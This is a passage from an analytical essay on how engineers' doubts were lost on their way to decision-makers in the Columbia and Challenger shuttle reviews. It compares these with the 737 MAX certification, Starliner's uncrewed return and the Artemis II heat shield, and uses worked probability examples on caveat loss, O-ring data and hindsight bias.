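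Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, changed his mind during these days. On 22 January he had written, in the email he never sent, that losing several tiles down to their dense bottom layer could be a grave hazard if it happened in the wrong place. The next day he argued with Schomburg about whether hot gas could burn through the wing. On Sunday 26 January he phoned two Boeing analysts, who told him they were confident in their work, and he accepted the result of the sixth scenario, a gouge of about 7 by 30 inches near the landing gear door. The analysts expected some damage to the door's aluminium skin but no burn-through, and Rocha reported no safety-of-flight issue.

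His change of mind was partly reasonable, because the new calculation addressed one of his worst fears. But the calculation still assumed that the foam had stopped at the dense layer of the tile, which no test with such a large piece of foam supported, and it did not cover the RCC.

In the same email, Rocha complained that the managers had received the wrong impression on Friday. He thought the Mission Evaluation Room had heard clearly that work remained, but that Ham had come away believing that the engineers had finished and could rule out any danger "with finality". McCormack promised to correct this. At the managers' meeting on 27 January, he told Ham that the analysis had still been under way on Friday, and that the engineers had now concluded that there was no safety-of-flight issue. The managers therefore learned that the analysis had been unfinished only when they were also told its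 conclusion, and the correction probably left them more confident than before.

That morning Doug Drewry, a structural engineering manager at Johnson Space Center, called Rocha and several other engineers to his office and asked whether they all agreed with the finding. They did, though they also knew that most of Johnson's structural engineers and the members of the team still wanted pictures of the wing. An engineer can think that damage is unlikely and still want to check, but in answering Drewry's question, as the Board reports it, the engineers could express only the first view.

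On 28 January a safety contractor asked whether any safety staff had been involved in the decision, and learned that one had been and that he agreed with the analysis. By then a manager could have counted Boeing's analysts, Rocha, the structural engineers and a safety engineer in favour of the finding. However, they were all endorsing the same analysis, so each additional endorsement added little support for it.

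About 90 minutes after Columbia broke up, NASA managers still planned to tell the public that NASA had reviewed the strike and that it was "not determined to be safety of flight issue", according to meeting minutes described in Spaceflight Now's *Team talked foam impact re-analysis just after disaster* (2003). The same minutes record that engineers were already re-analysing the foam data. The wording for the press was closer to the team's original conclusion than Ham's had been, because "not determined to be" an issue leaves open the possibility that it was one.

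### Tufte and the slide about "conservatism"

The best-known explanation for how the doubts were lost concerns a slide from the seven o'clock briefing. The engineers had titled it *Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration*. Edward Tufte, a Yale professor who studies how people present evidence, analysed the slide after the accident, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board printed his annotated version in its report.

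Tufte pointed out that "conservatism" in the title referred to the choice of models for predicting damage, not to the predicted damage to the tiles, but a manager could easily read the title as reassurance that the real damage would be less than predicted. Below it, the engineers arranged 11 sentences on six levels of headings and bullet points. They began with evidence that Crater had overpredicted the damage in tests. Halfway down, they noted that foam could get through the tile's coating if it was heavy and fast enough, and then do significant damage. They did not compare the foam ramp's 1,920 cubic inches with the test pieces' 3 cubic inches until the last line.

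Tufte suggested a different title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models". He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly" on the slide. In one place the word described an effect that was merely detectable in a calibration test, in another a 640-fold difference in size, and in another enough damage to kill everyone on board. (Copies of the slide differ. The Board's version attributes some of the test data to STS-107, Columbia's last flight, and another copy attributes it to STS-87, the flight of 1997. The second is almost certainly right.)

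Tufte's criticism of the slide is convincing, but it is harder to show that the slide affected the decision. A 2004 magazine article that Tufte reproduces in *the columbia evidence* calls the slide "pivotal" in NASA executives' failure to see the danger. Yet at their meeting, the managers heard only McCormack's spoken summary. Tufte notes that the slides also circulated by email, so some of the managers may have seen them, but the Board's account of the meeting gives no sign that anyone used them. McCormack had seen the slide and had heard the engineers stress the size mismatch aloud. He still left the mismatch out of his summary, so its position at the bottom of the slide cannot fully explain the omission.

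Ham had also received a clear warning about foam damage in Lambert Austin's email of 22 January, which had no bullet points, and she did not reopen the question of pictures. This suggests a better slide, or even a full account of the team's doubts, might not have changed her mind.

Tufte further weakened his argument by writing that damage to the tiles destroyed Columbia, when the fatal hole was in the RCC on the wing's leading edge. The slide was only about tiles, and the tests of 2003 suggested that the team had been roughly right about those. A clearer slide would have warned the managers about the wrong part of the wing, but it could still have helped. If they had learned that the team's main model was untested for debris of this size, they would have had a reason to order pictures, which might have shown the leading edge too.

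Others objected that Tufte was blaming a tool for bad thinking. William Drenttel noted in Design Observer's *Edward Tufte* (2003) that Tufte had blamed poor information design for the loss of Challenger and now wanted to do so again. In the online discussion of Tufte's *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science* (2005), a reader, Will Judge, argued that Microsoft Word was no safer than PowerPoint. In his experience, professionals buried their conclusions in long, repetitive reports or qualified them so heavily that no conclusion remained. Tufte replied that NASA's engineers would do much better if they wrote sentences with subjects and predicates. He also acknowledged that Boeing's staff had made the slides in two or three days, while Columbia was in trouble.

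In *powerpoint does rocket science and better techniques for technical reports*, Tufte writes that both the Columbia Accident Investigation Board and the Return to Flight Task Group, which reported in 2005, saw hundreds of NASA's slide presentations and agreed with him that technical reports are better. Their opinion is informed, since they had to work with the slides, but Tufte doesn't mention either board comparing decisions made from slides with decisions made from reports on the same problem.

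### Why doubts get lost

The Board described information in a hierarchy as getting "rolled-up", meaning that people shorten and simplify it at each level. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon called a similar process "uncertainty absorption", in which someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The next person cannot judge how well the evidence supports the conclusion, and can only trust the sender or start again. McCormack's summary fits this description well. The managers heard that an official tool and a thermal analysis had found no burn-through, but they could not tell from this that the engineers had set aside the tool's own prediction.

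March and Simon's idea does not predict whether a message will become more alarming or more reassuring as it is passed on. If a sender absorbed the uncertainty in an alarming report, the report would become more alarming. Explaining why the doubts on 24 January gave way to reassurance therefore also requires a factor that favoured reassurance.

One plausible explanation is that people are reluctant to pass on bad news. In a 1970 experiment by the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, students had to tell another person to phone home, where either good or bad news was waiting. The students were more willing to mention that the news was good than that it was bad, which psychologists call the "MUM effect". They had not caused the news and had nothing to lose by passing it on, so an engineer who expects trouble from his manager should be even more reluctant.

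NASA's engineers had reason to fear speaking up. Members of the Debris Assessment Team told the Board that their peers and managers might single them out for ridicule if they raised contrary views about a mission's safety. People in the managers' meetings felt pressure to keep quiet unless the subject was their own speciality, and to be brief even then. These fears and pressures fit the missing slide and Rocha's unsent email better than they fit McCormack, who did tell the managers that an entire tile might be gone.

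Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier studied longer chains in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015). They gave the first of ten people in each chain information about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical, and each person then told the next. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and came to differ between chains. People's own judgements of the risk survived better than the facts, because each person adjusted the message to fit their existing beliefs and so influenced the next person. In computer simulations, small initial biases tended to grow, even when the original message contradicted them.

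This is probably the closest match to what happened at NASA. The message shifted towards what the speakers already believed, so people who feared triclosan at the start would have passed on more fear. NASA's managers already believed that foam was a maintenance problem. The comparison is limited because the participants were discussing a chemical in consumer products, none of them had rank over another, and nobody's life depended on the result. NASA's chain was also much shorter than ten people, though its managers held a stronger prior belief than most people have about triclosan.

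The form of the question also helped make the finding appear more certain. The Board found that both meetings on 24 January concentrated on whether there was a safety-of-flight issue. The question allowed only a yes or a no, so an engineer who did not know whether the wing was sound had no proper way to say so. He could not call it an issue without proof, so his uncertainty counted as a "no".

Ham may have missed some information more because of her rank than because of anyone's choice of words. In a passage of the accident report quoted in Lee's *Bottom-up Thinker*, the Board concluded that her position in the hierarchy determined what information she would receive. She could have avoided this by phoning one of the analysts, as Schomburg did.

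### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Richard Feynman had found a similar gap at NASA 17 years earlier. In his appendix to the 1986 report on the Challenger accident, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. He pointed out that, at a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

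In his memoirs, Feynman describes asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that a failure of the shuttle's main engine would keep a flight from being completed. Two engineers wrote about 1 in 200, and the third wrote 1 in 300. The manager first wrote that he could not quantify it, but when Feynman pressed him, he said 1 in 100,000. This anecdote covers only four people, but they all worked on the same engine.

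The flight record supports the engineers. NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights. If the true risk had been 1 in 100, the chance of losing at least two by then would have been about 31 per cent. If it had been 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been about 1 in 1.6 million.

The managers may never have asked for the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, so the thousandfold gap between the two groups' figures does not show that somebody changed the engineers' estimate on its way up. Feynman suggested two explanations. The managers might have wanted to reassure the government in order to secure funds, or they might have sincerely believed their number, which would show an almost incredible lack of communication with their engineers. Only the second explanation involves the engineers' doubt being lost inside the organisation, and Feynman did not claim to know which was right.

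Even the best technical estimate of risk may leave out reviewers' mistakes. Tufte recalls reviewing NASA's later calculations of shuttle risk and telling the analysts that they had not included the risk of bad engineering analysis on the ground. By his rough count, such mistakes accounted for about 1.3 of the 2 losses in 113 flights, or 65 per cent. That share is debatable, but an estimate that covers only the hardware will be too low if reviewers sometimes dismiss real hazards.

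### A caveat passed through four people

Suppose that a finding starts out with an important caveat, and that four people in turn pass it on. Each of them keeps the caveat with a probability of 0.7. The chance that it reaches the final listener is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24

The caveat reaches the end of the chain only 24 per cent of the time, even though each person is more likely to keep it than to drop it. For it to get there 90 per cent of the time, each person would have to keep it about 97 per cent of the time.

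The final listener also has to interpret a finding that arrives without a caveat. Suppose she knows that half of all findings start with an important caveat, and that the chance of losing it over four relays is 0.76. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the finding she hears had a caveat and lost it is (0.5 × 0.76) ÷ (0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5), or 43 per cent.

| People who pass the finding on | Caveat arrives | If none arrives, chance that there was one |
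|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 23% |
| 2 | 49% | 34% |
| 3 | 34% | 40% |
| 4 | 24% | 43% |

Hearing no caveat after four relays lowers the chance only from 50 to 43 per cent, so she has learned very little. If she had spoken to someone who had heard the analysts directly, hearing no caveat would have lowered it to 23 per cent.

The 0.7 is invented, and real chains are less regular. Some caveats are more likely to be passed on than others. McCormack kept the doubts about the size and position of the strike but dropped the doubt about the model, perhaps because it takes longer to explain why a model might be wrong than to say that nobody knows where the foam hit. People can also put a caveat back, as Rocha tried to do on 26 January.

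A second route to the listener helps if it is independent of the first. If two independent chains each have a 24 per cent chance of delivering the caveat, the chance that at least one delivers it is 42 per cent. But if the people in both chains already believe that foam is harmless, they will tend to drop the same doubts, and the second chain adds little. Ham had a second source, Schomburg, but his view of the foam was much the same as hers.

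### When is it all right to shorten a finding?

Managers don't have time to sit through every analysis. At their meeting on 21 January, they had to deal with other problems before they got to the debris, including a shuttle that was 150 pounds too heavy for landing, a leaking water separator and a jammed camera. Somebody had to shorten the 40-minute briefing, and most of it could be left out because the managers did not need details such as the predicted temperature for each scenario.

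A fair test for leaving out a detail is whether the listener might decide differently if she knew it. By this test the size mismatch had to stay in, because it was a reason to get pictures. McCormack could have seen this, since a military officer had written to him two days earlier about a request to photograph the wing. Someone who shortens a finding without knowing what decisions depend on it has more reason to keep the main doubts in.

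The shorter version should also be no stronger than the original. Changing "we have not found a problem" to "there is no problem" saves hardly any time and alters the claim. Leaving out the reasons for a conclusion is less serious, provided the listener knows they exist and can ask for them. The managers could have asked for a technical paper on the debris analysis, but the Board found that nobody did.

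Keeping every caveat doesn't solve the problem, because if each finding comes with 15 qualifications, managers will learn to skip them and miss the important one. William Wood, another participant in the discussion with Tufte, proposed that engineers write as newspaper reporters do, with the most important points first, so that a reader who stops early misses only the less important ones. The engineers had done roughly the opposite when they put the size of the test pieces on the last line of their slide.

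McCormack could have given the managers such a summary in about 20 seconds: "Crater predicts a hole through the tile. We think it exaggerates, but nobody has tested it on foam even a hundredth of this size. If the foam hit the leading edge, our only formula predicts that it could go through, and we cannot tell from the film where it hit."

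## Do other engineering reviews show the same pattern?

Four other reviews give a rough test of whether a doubtful model, missing data and a finding stated with growing certainty usually occur together, which Columbia's review alone cannot show. The decision to launch the shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner both ended in disaster. When NASA decided to bring the Starliner capsule back without its crew in 2024 and to fly Artemis II around the Moon in 2026, people argued openly about a known fault in each case, and all the astronauts returned safely.

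### Challenger and the coldest launch

Challenger's two booster rockets were built in segments. Each rocket had three "field joints", each sealed by a pair of rubber O-rings. If hot gas got past both rings, it could destroy the shuttle. On several earlier flights, gas had eroded a primary ring or blown soot past it. The soot was worst on the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, when the rings were at about 53°F. Engineers afterwards found jet-black grease between the rings of two joints.

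On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company in Utah that made the boosters, heard that the temperature at the launch pad might fall to 18°F overnight, before a launch due at 9:38 the next morning. They asked for a teleconference with NASA's managers at Kennedy Space Center in Florida and Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters. The main source for what people said is testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

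Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, said the danger depended on how quickly they sealed. When a booster ignites, the pressure bends the joint and opens a gap, and the rubber ring has to spring out to fill it. In bench tests, the ring kept contact with the metal for the first 170 milliseconds, but a good seal was much less likely from then until about 330 milliseconds. Cold makes the rubber harder and the grease around it thicker, so Boisjoly feared that the primary ring would seal late or fail, and that by then the joint would have opened too far for the secondary ring to work.

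Thiokol recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F or warmer. NASA pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also left soot between its rings. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had left much more. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, but he knew the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". He and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well cold rubber springs back. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which compared the two shuttle accidents, this work had low priority partly because NASA thought such cold was unlikely to return to Florida.

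Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, did have some evidence from low temperatures. In two tests at 30°F, a full-sized ring had sealed under the pressure of a starting motor. But those tests used a special device instead of a real joint. The coldest test he knew of that included the putty protecting the rings was at 40°F, and technicians had smoothed the putty beforehand. As with Crater, the tests reproduced some features of the real case but left out others that mattered.

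On the morning of the launch, a crew inspecting the pad for ice measured the boosters' surface temperatures with an infrared instrument. The left booster read about 25°F, and the right one read about 8°F near its lower end, where the joint later failed. No launch rule covered surface temperature, so the crew did not report the readings, and they became known too late to be useful.

### What could the O-ring data show about 31°F?

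Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley describe a weakness in the discussion that night, in a paper excerpted by the University of Waterloo. The participants considered a plot of only the flights with ring damage. With damage at both 53°F and 75°F, such a plot seems to show that temperature hardly matters.

The undamaged flights change this. Engineers had recovered boosters from 23 earlier flights, and seven of those flights had eroded rings or soot, including all four launched below 65°F. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven would be:

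(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) = 840 ÷ 212,520 ≈ 1 in 253

Choosing 65°F as the dividing line after looking at the data makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. But Thiokol's engineers had already named cold as the danger for physical reasons, so the pattern was hardly found by searching the data.

Dalal and his colleagues published a fuller analysis in 1989, using only data available on the night before the launch. They fitted a logistic regression, which in its simplest form assumes that the probability p of damage to a joint depends on the temperature t like this:

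ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × t

The analysts estimated a and b from the data, then worked out how damage to a primary ring might lead to the failure of the whole joint. Their lower bound on the probability of a catastrophic failure was 13 per cent at 31°F, the temperature usually given for the launch, and 2 per cent at 60°F. If those bounds were the actual probabilities, waiting for a 60°F day would have saved 7 × (0.13 − 0.02), or about 0.8, expected lives among the crew of seven.

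The 13 per cent depends on a curve that nobody had tested below 53°F. In 1991 the statistician Michael Lavine replied that other curves fit the flights about equally well and give quite different answers at 31°F. Draper (1995) followed this up with six models for the erosion of a primary ring. He gave them equal weight at first, then adjusted the weights by how well each fitted the 23 flights:

| Model | Average estimate of the chance that a given joint erodes at 31°F | Weight after fitting the data |
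|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 90% | 29% |
| Complementary log-log (a differently shaped curve) | 97% | 28% |
| Probit (another curve) | 85% | 30% |
| Logistic, also using the pressure of leak tests | 88% | 6% |
| Logistic, with a bend in the temperature effect | 54% | 6% |
| No effect of temperature | 5% | 0.5% |

The first five models give almost the same expected number of eroded joints across the temperatures at which shuttles had flown, so someone who checked only their fit could not have chosen between estimates of 54 and 97 per cent. Draper averaged all six models and got 88 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 33 to 100, wider than the single logistic model's interval of 50 to 100. He reckoned that the combined estimate was about as informative as observing one joint at 31°F.

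Lavine also tried assuming only that joints erode independently and that cold never makes erosion less likely. He again got a range of 33 to 100 per cent for the probability that a joint would erode. The lower end matches the coldest flight, on which two of the six joints had eroded. Erosion should be at least as likely on a colder launch, but the data don't rule out any higher probability.

*Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data* (2008) goes further and argues that such regression models are inherently unsuited to forecasts outside the sampled temperatures. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz want experts to judge how strongly cold affects the rings, and to see how the forecast changes with that judgement. Their argument makes it hard to treat the 13 per cent figure as a measurement.

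But the decision does not need such a precise figure. Only one model made 31°F look ordinary, and data from earlier flights had almost ruled it out. Draper concluded that adding model uncertainty strengthened the case against launching. Erosion of a primary ring was still only the first step towards disaster, and the rings had survived it before, so the remaining question was whether the secondary seal would hold. The best evidence on this was Boisjoly's argument about timing, which gave no reason to be confident in the seal.

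Someone could have compared the damaged and undamaged flights in an evening, but it seems nobody did. *Reflections on safety*, a commentary on the accident, cites the Commission's finding that nobody ever carefully analyzed the O-rings' flight history.

### Proving that a seal would fail

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the day before a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules. He said NASA might have to wait until April if the limit were 53°F.

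NASA officials had reason to question the 53°F limit. Thiokol chose it because it was the lowest temperature on record, and no test had shown that the seals became dangerous just below it. The officials told the Commission that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Even Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy and an opponent of the launch, said he could see why NASA disputed 53°F, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature for which the motor was qualified.

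A weak argument for the exact limit is a reason to ask for a better limit or to wait, but the teleconference moved toward launching. Thiokol's people asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision.

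Lund later explained why he had changed his mind. Thiokol was used to defending its claim that the boosters were ready, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He said he should have noticed this reversal but did not. Mason played down the effect of NASA's remarks on his own thinking. But the Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

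During the hearings, Richard Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that the engineers could never have proved the seals would fail, because five of the six joints held. As with Columbia's wing, a risk could be far too high to accept and still too low for anyone to prove that disaster would follow.

When the call resumed at about 11 p.m., Thiokol's managers said that cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and they recommended launching. Two hours earlier, the engineers had given the same lack of data as a reason to stay within the conditions of earlier flights. The managers also argued that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as one had on the worst earlier flight and still seal, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. In making the second argument, they left out Boisjoly's point that cold might delay the primary ring's sealing until the secondary ring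 could no longer seal.

Almost none of this reached the people in charge of the launch. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program's manager, to say that bad weather at sea might prevent the recovery of the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention the O-rings, because he thought the issue belonged at his own level and that Thiokol and Marshall had settled it. At 5 a.m. he and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold but that the matter was resolved. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

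Marshall's managers had not passed on other doubts either. In July 1985, Mulloy had placed a formal constraint on launches because of the O-rings, then waived it six times in a row. Aldrich did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Unlike Columbia's managers, who heard a weakened version of their engineers' doubts, the managers above Marshall heard none.

### What the reviewers of the 737 MAX knew

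Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and one in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a sensor gave a false reading of the angle at which the wing met the air. This set off MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and allowed it to move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times the original limit. In 2020 the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that flight-test staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew of these changes, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need said they had not known.

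The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel convened by the FAA, had already found in 2019 that Boeing's certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as one complete function. The relevant facts were spread over many documents, which made it hard for any reviewer to judge the whole. Some of the ignorance had a worse cause. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training. (A jury acquitted one of the two of fraud in 2022.)

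The doubtful model in this case was the assumption in Boeing's hazard analysis that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and correct it within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by triggering the movement without simulating the sensor failure that would cause it. The tests therefore showed how pilots react to the movement alone, without the stall warning and the alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings that would come at the same time. Congressional investigators found that in an earlier simulator session, in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had judged the result catastrophic.

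After the first crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond to such a failure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. In early December 2018, its analysts estimated that without a fix, a fleet of about 4,800 aircraft flying for decades could have about 15 more fatal crashes. The risk in the meantime looked small because only a few hundred aircraft were in service and the fix was supposed to come soon.

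The estimate of fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 to 45 years works out to roughly one crash for every 10,000 to 14,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. Fewer than 400 aircraft were in service during the 14 weeks between the estimate and the second crash, so the fleet flew about 100 such years in that time. If the estimate was right, the chance of a crash in that period was about 1 per cent. The second crash is therefore strong evidence that the true risk was higher, though one crash does not prove the estimate wrong.

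In the 737 MAX case, reviewers were confident about an earlier, weaker version of the software, and not all of them received the news that would have worried them. This differs from Columbia's third failure, in which later speakers dropped a doubt that analysts had stated. The December 2018 estimate was alarming enough by itself, and the FAA had it in time to act.

### Starliner came home empty

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station in June 2024, on a test flight planned for eight to 14 days. Several thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and it could no longer manoeuvre properly. The mission team regained control and docked the capsule. NASA then spent weeks studying flight data and testing a thruster on the ground. It brought the capsule back without a crew that September, and the astronauts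 came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

The engineers understood the thrusters no better than their predecessors had understood foam. They could not fully explain the failures, so they could not say with confidence how the thrusters would behave on the way down. NASA also lacked data. SpaceQ reports that investigators later found that the agency's "hands-off contract approach" had limited its insight into how Boeing developed the capsule. But this time NASA treated the uncertainty as a reason not to fly the crew on Starliner. It did not require proof that the capsule would kill them before looking for another way to bring them home.

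The choice was easier than the one Columbia's managers would have faced, because another spacecraft could collect the astronauts and the station could support them until it arrived. The decision still wasn't trivial, because NASA wanted two companies able to carry astronauts, and leaving Starliner's crew on the station was a public setback for one of them.

The capsule landed safely in New Mexico, so the astronauts would probably have survived the trip. This does not show that NASA was too cautious, because even if the risk of losing them had been 5 per cent, an empty capsule would have landed safely 19 times out of 20. NASASpaceflight (2026) also reports another propulsion failure during the return, which the capsule made without full protection against additional faults, so some of the margin that NASA had worried about was gone.

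NASA's independent investigators were much more critical of the rest of the mission in their findings, published in February 2026. Jared Isaacman, by then the agency's head, said that the wish to have two providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions, according to NASA's announcement. WLRN (2026) reports that the investigators called the leadership "overly risk-tolerant", and that more than 30 launch attempts had produced schedule pressure and fatigue. The cause of the thruster failures was still unknown. Starliner's two earlier uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022, had also had problems. In a letter quoted by The Space Review, Isaacman wrote that the inquiries into those flights had not found the root cause or had not acted on it sufficiently.

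The same program produced two quite different reviews. When NASA put the crew aboard, it relied on a propulsion system whose earlier faults it had not properly explained, and it took reassurance from two flights that had gone wrong. When it had to bring the crew back, the failures were recent, and it treated the lack of an explanation as a reason not to fly them home in the capsule. Even then, open argument had limits. Isaacman said that NASA should have classed the flight as a serious mishap from the start, and ClickOrlando (2026) reports that he blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing on board and flights on schedule. NASA gave the flight its highest mishap classification, Type A, only when it released the report.

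### The Orion heat shield

The heat shield on Orion, NASA's capsule for flights to the Moon, is made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away during re-entry. After the uncrewed Artemis I flight, inspectors found cracks and 103 places where the charred layer had broken off, which was more damage than anyone had expected. NASA still decided to fly four astronauts on Artemis II behind the same kind of shield.

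Its case depended on an explanation of the damage. Artemis I had made a "skip" re-entry, dipping into the atmosphere and rising again before the final descent. Engineers heated samples of Avcoat in an arc jet, which blows extremely hot gas at a test piece, and concluded that the skip had let gas build up inside the material until it cracked. For Artemis II, they shortened the distance Orion could fly between entering the atmosphere and landing, so the shield would spend less time at the temperatures that had caused the damage.

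Charles Camarda, a heat-shield researcher and former astronaut who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, called the decision "playing Russian roulette" with the crew, according to Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals*. Feynman had made the same comparison about the shuttle launches that preceded Challenger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the comparison was possible only in hindsight, because a person playing Russian roulette knows he might die, and NASA's managers had not seen their launches that way. That defence doesn't apply to Artemis II, because everyone involved knew about the damage to the first shield and the argument took place before the flight.

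The model is in doubt because tests on samples can show that trapped gas cracks Avcoat, but cannot fully show how cracks will spread across a whole shield or whether another cause also contributed on Artemis I. The arc jet could reproduce the heating, but the only complete test of the new path was to fly it, and NASA chose to do so with people aboard. In its favour, NASA had the damaged shield from Artemis I to examine, far more evidence than Columbia's engineers had, and it changed the flight because of what it found.

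Artemis II splashed down on 10 April 2026 with its crew unharmed. Ten days later NASA (2026) reported that divers' pictures and a first inspection showed much less damage than on Artemis I. In October NASA reported that a fuller review had found nine spots of lost char, compared with 103 on the earlier shield. NASA said this proved the new path effective. Tests on samples cut from the shield are continuing, and according to The Vanguard USA's *NASA* (2026), later shields will use Avcoat that is more uniform and lets gas through more easily.

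The crew's survival is only weak evidence about who judged the risk correctly if both sides thought survival very likely. If a critic had put the risk of a fatal failure at 5 per cent and a defender had put it at 0.1 per cent, the critic would have given a safe return a probability of 95 per cent and the defender 99.9 per cent. Someone who thought the two equally credible before the flight should afterwards give the critic a 49 per cent chance of being right, down from 50.

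The number of damaged spots is much better evidence, because the two sides could have expected different counts. Suppose a large drop had a 90 per cent chance if NASA's explanation was right and a 20 per cent chance if it was wrong. After seeing the drop NASA predicted, an observer who began at 50 per cent should give the explanation 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but the example shows why engineers should inspect the shield even after a perfect landing.

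Whether the review was sound still depends on what NASA knew before April about how well its tests supported the explanation and whether the crew would survive if the explanation was wrong. The flight provided data on char loss from only one shield and did not show how much more damage the capsule could have survived. NASA's figure for the improvement, "a factor of ten", comes from comparing only two shields.

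### Which parts of the pattern separate good reviews from bad?

Side by side, the four reviews look like this:

| Review | Where the model was doubtful | What was missing | What happened to the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger's launch | Seal records from 53°F and up, applied to about 31°F | Data on cold rubber | The launch's senior managers did not hear it |
| Approval of the 737 MAX | Pilots tested without the accompanying alarms | A complete account of MCAS | Key reviewers knew only the earlier design |
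| Starliner's return | No full explanation of the thruster failures | The root cause | NASA sent the capsule home empty |
| Artemis II | Tests on samples, applied to a whole shield | A flight on the new path | NASA heard the objections and flew |

The first two problems appear in all four cases, including the reviews that ended well. This is expected, because engineers with a tested model and all the data would rarely need a difficult review. The last column separates the cases better, since the doubt failed to reach important reviewers in both disasters but reached them in the other two cases. However, four cases chosen because they are famous cannot establish that this pattern holds generally. Reviewers can also hear an objection and wrongly reject it, so the last column alone cannot show whether the Artemis II review reached the right conclusion.

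The first of two old objections to the whole comparison is hindsight. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read about events such as a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups that the event had ended in different ways, then asked how likely each ending would have seemed to someone who did not know the result. People gave a higher probability to the ending they had been told. That ending also changed which facts they saw as relevant, and they were largely unaware of its influence.

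Accident investigators, like Fischhoff's readers, know the outcome, so they know that the O-ring memo mattered and many other memos did not. Witnesses know it too. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, recalled that Thiokol had wanted a delay as early as the first call on the afternoon of 27 January. Reinartz, on the same call, remembered only questions that needed looking into. Lucas said he was certain he would have objected to the launch if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed it. He may well have been right, but he said this after seven people had died, when it would have been hard to say anything else. Mulloy and Hardy had heard the engineers' full case that night and were not convinced. The Commission's view that a launch would have been highly unlikely if the top managers had known all the facts is therefore only plausible.

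As with Columbia, the safest evidence is what people wrote or said beforehand. Thiokol's chart recommending 53°F dates from the night before the launch. The FAA made its estimate of 15 crashes three months before the second crash, and Camarda warned publicly about Artemis II before anyone knew how the flight would end. But investigators still choose afterwards which of these records to quote.

The selection problem is harder because boards of inquiry study accidents. Hardly anyone writes a long report about a case in which a manager dismissed an engineer's warning and the flight went safely because the hazard wasn't real.

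Suppose an organisation dismisses 1,000 alarms and ten of them lead to accidents. Investigators study the ten and find a doubtful model, missing data and a lost caveat in eight. That sounds damning, but everything depends on the 990 dismissals that nobody studied:

| Share of the harmless dismissals with all three problems | Accidents where all three are present | Accidents where they are not |
|---|---|---|
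| 20% (198 of 990) | 8 in 206, or 3.9% | 2 in 794, or 0.25% |
| 80% (792 of 990) | 8 in 800, or 1% | 2 in 200, or 1% |

The accident reports would be identical in both rows, but the three problems make an accident about 15 times as likely in the first row and make no difference in the second. In the second case, a reviewer who treated them as a warning sign would be wasting effort.

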